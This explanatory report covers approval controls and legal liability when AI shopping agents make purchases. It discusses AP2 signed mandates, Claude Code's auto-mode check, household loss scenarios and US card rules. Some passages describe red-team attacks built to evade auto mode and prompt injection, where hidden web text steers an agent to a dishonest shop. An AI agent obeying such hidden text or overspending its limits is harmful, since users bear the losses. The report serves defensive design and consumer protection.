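Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes another Anthropic study, in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but still watched for problems, interrupting more often when something seemed unusual. Coding allows time for this, since the longest sessions run for more than forty minutes. Paying for headphones takes seconds, so a shopper could interrupt only if the system built in a delay.

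An automated check might help with shopping as well. In Anthropic's test, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. A similar check could compare each order with the customer's request and prompt the customer only when the two didn't seem to match. Like auto mode, it could also bring back manual approval after three blocked actions in a row.

But a wrong item is harder to recognize than a dangerous command. Deleting a company's database is bad for almost any user, while buying studio headphones is a mistake only if the user wanted them for running. Attackers would also adapt to the check. Even after Anthropic improved the check, it missed 7% of the attacks that the safety firm Apollo Research had designed to get past auto mode. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves.

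### Making advance approval checkable

If users approve purchases in advance, someone other than the agent needs to be able to check the rules. AP2, one public design for this, sets out two kinds of signed mandate in its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the Payment Mandate covers how it may pay.

If the user approves a finished order, both mandates are "closed", meaning they apply only to that order. If the user will be away, they sign "open" mandates with conditions. Eco, a vendor's guide to the protocol, lists allowed merchants and acceptable items among the Checkout Mandate's conditions. The Payment Mandate can specify a budget and the permitted cards.

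Suppose a customer wants headphones for at most $150 and won't be available to approve the order. The agent first states its interpretation of the request, then drafts the two open mandates and sends them to a "Trusted Surface", a screen that must run on ordinary software, not a language model. The customer reads the conditions there and confirms them with a face scan or similar check, and the software signs the mandates.

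Each open mandate contains the agent's public key, so another program can't use it. AP2 recommends that the mandate expire as soon as the task allows.

In AP2's *Flow Examples*, the agent next fills a basket and the shop signs the order. The agent then writes closed mandates for that order and signs them with its own key. As Aviv notes, the customer has signed before the basket exists, the reverse of the sequence used when they are present.

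The credential provider, which supplies the payment details, compares the payment with the customer's limits before it releases a token. If a card network is involved, it does the same. The shop checks that the order is the one it signed and that it meets the customer's conditions. The shop's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that order.

These last checks use a hash, a short code that software calculates from the contents of the order. If someone changes the item or the price, the code no longer matches.

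The issuer may get less out of this than the other companies. AP2's documentation allows the customer's wallet to share the Payment Mandate with the issuer and the payment message to include a signal that an agent is involved. But the rules on who must check a mandate don't assign the issuer a task.

With two mandates, the budget can also go to the payment companies while the shop receives only the conditions about the goods. The shop then doesn't need to know that a customer looking at $120 headphones would have paid $150.

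The design has some weak points. AP2 lets the agent's provider sign with its own key instead of the customer's if the other companies trust that provider. The shop is also responsible for checking the Checkout Mandate, so if the list of allowed merchants appears only there, a dishonest shop would be the one checking whether it is on the list. Putting the list in the Payment Mandate too would be safer, because the credential provider could check it there.

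To prevent double purchases, AP2 forbids the agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the last one. That rule works only if the agent follows it, so the credential provider should ideally keep its own record of which mandates the agent has used. The rule also suits a single task better than a monthly grocery budget, which needs many purchases under one permission and someone to track the total. AP2 lets companies define new kinds of conditions, so they could create one for a monthly budget.

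### What a vague instruction leaves open

A company that adds a condition to AP2 must define its format and the exact procedure for testing it. A price limit of $150 or a model number is easy to test, but "good for running" is hard to test unless someone writes a procedure for deciding which headphones qualify.

"Wireless headphones under $150" could describe hundreds of products, and the agent could buy any of them with valid signatures. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* explains how the agent chooses in a version of AP2 where the user signs a goal in ordinary language. The agent collects offers, which include text written by the merchants, and fills the basket with the ones it ranks highest, but the signed goal doesn't cover that ranking.

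The paper's example of a goal is "buy Nike Pegasus 41 men's size 10", which settles the brand, model and size but leaves the agent to choose the color and seller. The customer has done most of the shopping before delegating, which makes the delegation safer but less useful.

Under AP2, a shop can require the customer to confirm an order if the request doesn't name a specific product and the shop is unsure whether it can meet the customer's needs. It does this by responding with an error called "unresolved_constraint". Honest shops may do this to avoid returns, but a shop that mainly wants the sale has little reason to risk losing it. It would therefore be better if the agent's software also asked the customer to confirm whenever an instruction left too many products open.

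### How much a household could lose

Several designs fall between approving every purchase and approving none. Under the approval thresholds Visa described in June, the agent would ask only about larger purchases. It could instead ask only about purchases from unfamiliar shops, or announce an order and wait a day before paying.

Suppose a household normally places 14 orders a month through an agent:

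- four grocery deliveries at $130
- eight small orders at $15
- two larger orders at $80, one of them from a shop the household hasn't used before

The total is $800, and the household's card has $5,000 of available credit.

Suppose a fault or a hijacker makes the agent buy as many useless things as its rules allow, starting on the first day of the month. For simplicity, assume that the bank notices nothing, no shop gives a refund, and the household refuses any bad order the agent asks about.

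| Rule | Requests in a normal month | Most the agent can spend before it has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every order | 14 | $0 |
| Ask above $50, with no monthly limit | 6 | $5,000 |
| Ask above $50, with an $800 monthly limit | 6 | $800 |
| Ask only at new shops, with an $800 monthly limit | 1 | $800 |
| Send a notice and wait 24 hours, with an $800 monthly limit | None, but 14 notices | $800 if nobody reads the notices |
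| Ask above $50, or when spending since the last approval would pass $100 | Usually 6 | $100 |

A threshold alone does little to limit the total loss. The agent could use up the card's credit by placing 100 orders at $50 each without asking for approval. If the threshold were lowered to $20, it could do the same with 250 orders. The monthly limit reduces the loss to $800, but that could double if the agent spent $800 on the last day of one month and another $800 the next morning.

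The threshold still helps catch wrong items. If the agent chose the wrong headphones at $120, the household would see them before paying. Under the rule for new shops, the same mistake would go through if the household had bought from that shop before.

Requiring approval only for purchases from new shops protects better against a fraudulent seller that opened last week, and it takes just one approval a month. But the agent could place an $800 order at a familiar shop without asking, and it might treat every new seller on a marketplace as familiar.

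The 24-hour wait lets the household stop a purchase, much as experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent. The wait would work well for paper towels but very badly for concert tickets, which could sell out in that time. Purchases also go through if no one objects, so a family on vacation without their phones would be protected only by the monthly limit.

The last rule limits the loss to $100 and would usually need no more approvals than an ordinary $50 threshold. Each approval resets the count, and the household could then place six $15 orders before the agent had to ask about a seventh. But someone has to keep a reliable count, even when the user has several cards in the wallet.

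The $0 in the first row depends heavily on the household reading every request. If it caught bad orders only as often as the testers caught dangerous commands (13.6%), it would approve about 86 of every 100 bad orders. At 14 requests a month, it would also pass its fiftieth request in the fourth month. It is unclear whether attention fades as much over four months as it does in one sitting, but the household seems more likely to look properly at six requests for orders of $80 or more than at 14 that include every order of paper towels.

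A household could also start by approving every purchase, then delegate one routine purchase at a time. After a few months, the agent might ask to reorder the same paper towels from the same shop once a month for six months, at up to $15 per order. The household would lose at most $90 if every order went wrong.

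## Who pays when an agent's purchase goes wrong

The household might get its $90 back even if every one of those paper towel orders went wrong. That depends largely on whether US law treats the agent like a thief with a stolen card or like a relative who borrowed it. A cardholder owes little or nothing for what the thief buys, but usually has to pay for what the relative buys, even if the relative ignored instructions.

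### What counts as unauthorized

Regulation Z for credit cards and Regulation E for debit cards both limit how much a consumer can lose to "unauthorized" use. A payment the issuer approved can still be unauthorized in this legal sense, since the issuer may learn later that a thief made the purchase.

Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, credit card use is unauthorized if someone other than the cardholder makes the purchase without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder gets no benefit from it. Actual authority is permission the cardholder gave. Implied authority covers whatever naturally goes with that permission, and apparent authority exists when the cardholder's behavior led others to believe there was permission. The cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use, and nothing if a thief ordered online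 with only the details printed on the card.

The debit card rules are harsher on people who report a problem late. Under eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, someone who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning about it owes at most $50. After that, the maximum is $500. If the user waits more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing an unauthorized transfer, there is no maximum for transfers made after those 60 days.

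*Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) gives the example of someone who learns on Monday that their debit card is gone. A thief spends $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, and the owner calls the bank on Friday. The owner owes $500, but would have owed only $50 if they had called on Wednesday. Carelessness doesn't raise these amounts, even if the owner wrote the PIN on the card.

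The card networks promise that cardholders will pay nothing for unauthorized transactions, with some exclusions. Issuers also have to prove that a disputed payment was authorized, according to *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks. But neither the networks' promise nor the liability caps help a customer whose purchase the law treats as authorized.

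Credit card users can also dispute a charge for goods they did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed, without complaining to the shop first. Regulation E gives debit card users no equivalent right, as NAFCU's *Disputed Territory* (2020) explains, so they depend on the chargeback rights that the card networks offer voluntarily.

### Whether the agent had permission

Under the commentary on both Regulation Z and Regulation E, a consumer who gives a card to a family member or co-worker is liable for purchases that exceed the authority given. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, which covers Regulation E, describes the consumer as "fully liable". Both regulations make an exception if the consumer has already told the bank that the person may no longer use the card.

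If an AI agent counts as such a person, a customer who set a $150 limit would still owe the bank for a $190 pair of headphones the agent bought. The limit protects the customer if software enforces it before the payment, but it gives them little basis for disputing the charge with the bank afterward. A customer who stops trusting an agent should tell the bank, because removing the card from ChatGPT may not count as notice.

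Lawyers disagree about how settled the law is on who pays. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by Goodwin, a law firm that advises payment companies, calls the question of whether the user or the bank is liable "largely settled". It argues that users who give their credentials to someone else, human or AI, are responsible for the resulting transactions unless someone had told the bank that the permission was revoked, or the bank broke its own security procedures.

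The Consumer Bankers Association is more cautious, although its members would benefit from Goodwin's reading. It says it is "at best, unclear" whether letting an agent buy things gives the agent the kind of authority Regulation Z describes. It also asks what happens if someone compromises the agent, and whether the user has really handed over an "access device", Regulation E's term for a card, PIN or other means of paying from an account.

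Some lawyers worry that banks will end up paying. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that banks may end up "underwriting the risk" of agents' mistakes, and notes that the errors banks must deal with include incorrect transfers as well as unauthorized ones. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* suggests that the customer could bear the loss instead. In its example, an agent buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. The transfer may count as authorized because the customer gave the agent access, which would leave the customer without the usual dispute rights.

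Consumer groups have said less in public. The National Consumer Law Center and the Consumer Federation of America attended the bankers' symposium behind the white paper, but the symposium's rules kept comments anonymous. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, has asked the CFPB to update Regulation E so that people who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors fixed, according to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026).

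A consumer could argue that software is not a "person" and that the commentary's examples are all human. The consumer could add that the agent in ChatGPT Wallet never receives the real card number. But unauthorized use requires a person other than the consumer, so if the agent is only a tool, a court might decide that the consumer made the purchase. Goodwin's reading therefore seems more likely to prevail when an agent makes a mistake, and less convincing when a criminal has taken control of it.

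Regulators have not settled who pays. Chargeflow, which sells dispute services to merchants, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026. In September, Federal Reserve Governor Christopher Waller named liability as one of the open problems in agent shopping. The same month, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said it was not the time for new laws on agents, but warned companies against using agents to escape blame.

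Other governments may act sooner. On 11 November, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would let consumers choose whether an agent must confirm every purchase, only some, or none. Consumers would keep their legal rights whichever they chose. The UK Treasury has consulted on whether its rules about consent and losses need to change for agent payments.

### Visa's answer

Visa's Jack Forestell said in June that agent purchases would follow essentially the usual dispute rules. He told Ortutay and Sweet that Visa was changing its tokens and the data it collects to prevent cases where the consumer and the merchant both did their part but "something happened in the middle". That plan doesn't settle who pays if such a case still occurs. Axios reported that Visa would handle chargebacks and refunds under the OpenAI deal, but handling them doesn't mean that Visa absorbs the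 loss.

Visa released its framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). According to Chargeflow's summary, the 24 October edition of Visa's rulebook makes the cardholder responsible for any actions taken by an "Agentic Payment Provider", which in ChatGPT Wallet would presumably be OpenAI. *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a newsletter from the technology company TinyFish, quotes the rule as treating the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction".

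As written, this makes the cardholder responsible for much of Forestell's middle category. The rules also require the provider to verify the cardholder's identity, buy only according to criteria the cardholder has set, and keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days. Visa can disqualify a provider from the program.

Visa's rule cannot override federal law. Benton notes that under Regulation E, a bank can't use an agreement to make a consumer pay more for unauthorized transfers than the regulation allows. Visa's rule matters more where federal law gives the consumer no protection, as with many debit card disputes over goods.

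Visa has not added a separate dispute procedure for agent purchases. TinyFish found no dispute code for them in either Visa's or Mastercard's public guides, so banks have to fit each complaint into a category designed for human shoppers. Visa's consultants have written that payments made without a human present need new "liability frameworks". Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* describes the split of liability between merchant, issuer and agent platform as largely unresolved when a dispute goes beyond plain fraud.

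### Four bad purchases

The table gives the likely result of four purchases under current law and card rules. The debit column applies if the user reports the problem promptly.

| What happens | Who probably pays, credit card | Who probably pays, debit card | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief gets into the ChatGPT account and buys a $140 gift card | Issuer or shop | Issuer or shop | Fairly certain |
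| The user approves the wrong headphones | User | User | Fairly certain |
| The agent buys the wrong headphones within a preset limit | User, though the shop could lose a dispute | User | Likely for debit, less so for credit |
| Hidden text sends the agent to a dishonest shop, which ships junk | Shop | Shop if Visa's chargeback rules cover it, otherwise probably the user | Uncertain, especially for debit |

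A thief's purchase is the easiest case because the user gave the thief no authority. Regulation Z accepts biometrics as a way to identify a cardholder, so if the thief passed the wallet's face or fingerprint check, the user might lose the protection that applies when a thief has only the card's printed details. The most the user could then legally owe on a credit card would be $50, and the network's promise would probably reduce that to nothing.

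The harder part may be convincing the issuer that a thief made the purchase. Before making the user pay, the issuer has to investigate reasonably. The CFPB suggests comparing the purchase with the user's habits and checking where the goods went. The issuer can't reject the claim just because the user hasn't filed a police report. But someone who let a teenager shop through their account would probably owe for whatever the teenager bought, just like someone who lent out a card.

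A user who approves the wrong headphones has the weakest claim. If a user wanted a pair for running but approved bulky studio headphones that the shop described accurately, the shop delivered what the user agreed to buy, so the user would have to rely on its return policy. Pogorelec reports that cards in ChatGPT Wallet keep their protections for "eligible disputes", but a change of mind is unlikely to be eligible. If the shop sent a different model from the one on the approval screen, the user could dispute the charge.

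ChatGPT Wallet doesn't yet let an agent buy within a preset limit without approval, so the third case is hypothetical. In it, the user gives the agent permission to buy headphones for under $150, and the agent buys the wrong pair for $120. If the agent paid with a debit card, the user would probably bear the loss under the rule about exceeding authority.

If the user paid by credit card, they might claim that they never accepted the headphones. Goodwin expects some customers to try this and calls it "buyer's remorse dressed up as a Regulation Z dispute". If the issuer credits the customer, the shop bears the loss in practice, although it may have done nothing wrong. A shop with too many chargebacks can also face penalties or lose the ability to take cards.

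A customer who keeps the headphones will find it harder to claim unauthorized use, because the law counts a use as unauthorized only if the customer got no benefit from it. The bankers' white paper cites a Connecticut case in which a man received $25 a month for letting someone else use his account. The court held that he had benefited, so he couldn't claim unauthorized use.

Company cards can carry less protection. If an issuer provides ten or more cards for an organization's employees, the issuer and the organization can agree to set aside Regulation Z's limits on liability for unauthorized use. A business that lets a coding agent buy computing time overnight should check that agreement before relying on the $50 cap.

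Prompt injection is the least certain case. Regulation Z's commentary counts a transaction as unauthorized if someone "otherwise initiated the transaction, through fraud or robbery". A user could argue that this covers a criminal who hides instructions on a web page. The issuer could reply that the agent initiated the payment with the user's permission, and that the criminal only influenced its choice. Regulation E's wording is narrower. It refers to someone who obtained the access device through fraud, and the author of the hidden text may never have had the card or the token.

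Complaining about the goods may work better than arguing about who initiated the payment. If the dishonest shop sends junk or nothing, a credit card user can dispute the charge even if they approved the order. The shop would then owe the money, and if it had disappeared, its acquirer would probably have to cover the loss. But if the hidden text led the agent to buy a real, overpriced pair that matched its description, a complaint about the goods would fail too.

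These remedies apply because the agent pays by card. FBT Gibbons notes that x402, which lets agents pay in stablecoins (digital currency tied to ordinary money), has no chargebacks. An agent that chose x402 to save on fees could leave its user without any standard way to get the money back.

### A claim against OpenAI

A user who can't recover the money from the bank or the shop might blame the company that runs the agent. Goodwin considers that company's liability the real open question, and expects courts to decide it case by case, based on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

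Spending limits and merchant restrictions could help the user here. If OpenAI promised to enforce a $150 limit and its agent spent $190, the breach would be fairly clear, even though the user might still owe the bank. A breach of an unwritten condition is much harder to prove. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a flight that meets every stated condition but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The passenger could argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition, and a runner could make a similar argument about bulky studio headphones.

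Few people would go to court over $120. People at the bankers' symposium doubted that consumers would bring many small claims, because online services often require arbitration and restrict class actions. Large merchants may be able to negotiate contracts that make the agent's provider cover such losses, but Goodwin thinks small shops are less likely to have that bargaining power.

### The approval record as evidence

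ChatGPT Wallet's approval step creates a record that can be used to settle many of these disputes. If a user claims they never agreed to buy $140 headphones, the shop or issuer could point to an order showing the item and total, followed by a successful face scan. Chargeflow advises merchants to keep a signed consent record for every agent order because it may rebut such a claim.

A user who approves a request without reading it may have to pay for any mistake, because the approval is evidence that they authorized the purchase. A face scan gives the issuer much stronger evidence than a typed card number, which someone else could have copied.

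But the same record shows what the user did not approve. If they approved $140 at one shop and were charged $169, or were charged by a different shop, they have more than their word as evidence. The record could also reveal a second charge for a single order. If an agent is hijacked after the approval, the record may be the user's best evidence that the payment was unauthorized.

The record helps more when it is specific. TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This* contrasts an instruction to buy a particular item from a particular seller, under $200 and by Friday, with "find me something good". Almost any purchase could satisfy the second instruction. The signed mandates in Google's AP2 have the same weakness if their conditions are broad.

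An order record also doesn't show why the agent chose a product. TinyFish points out that dispute files have no field for the user's original instruction or for how the agent interpreted it. If the agent dropped a detail such as "for running", the ChatGPT conversation might show the mistake, but the issuer wouldn't normally see that conversation.

The user may also need to save a copy of the order confirmation, which Visa requires the provider to keep available for at least 120 days after the payment is processed. Suppose a credit card charge first appears on a statement 30 days after processing. The user then has 60 days to report a billing error, and the issuer can take up to 90 more days to resolve it. The dispute could last until day 180, two months after the provider may have removed the confirmation.
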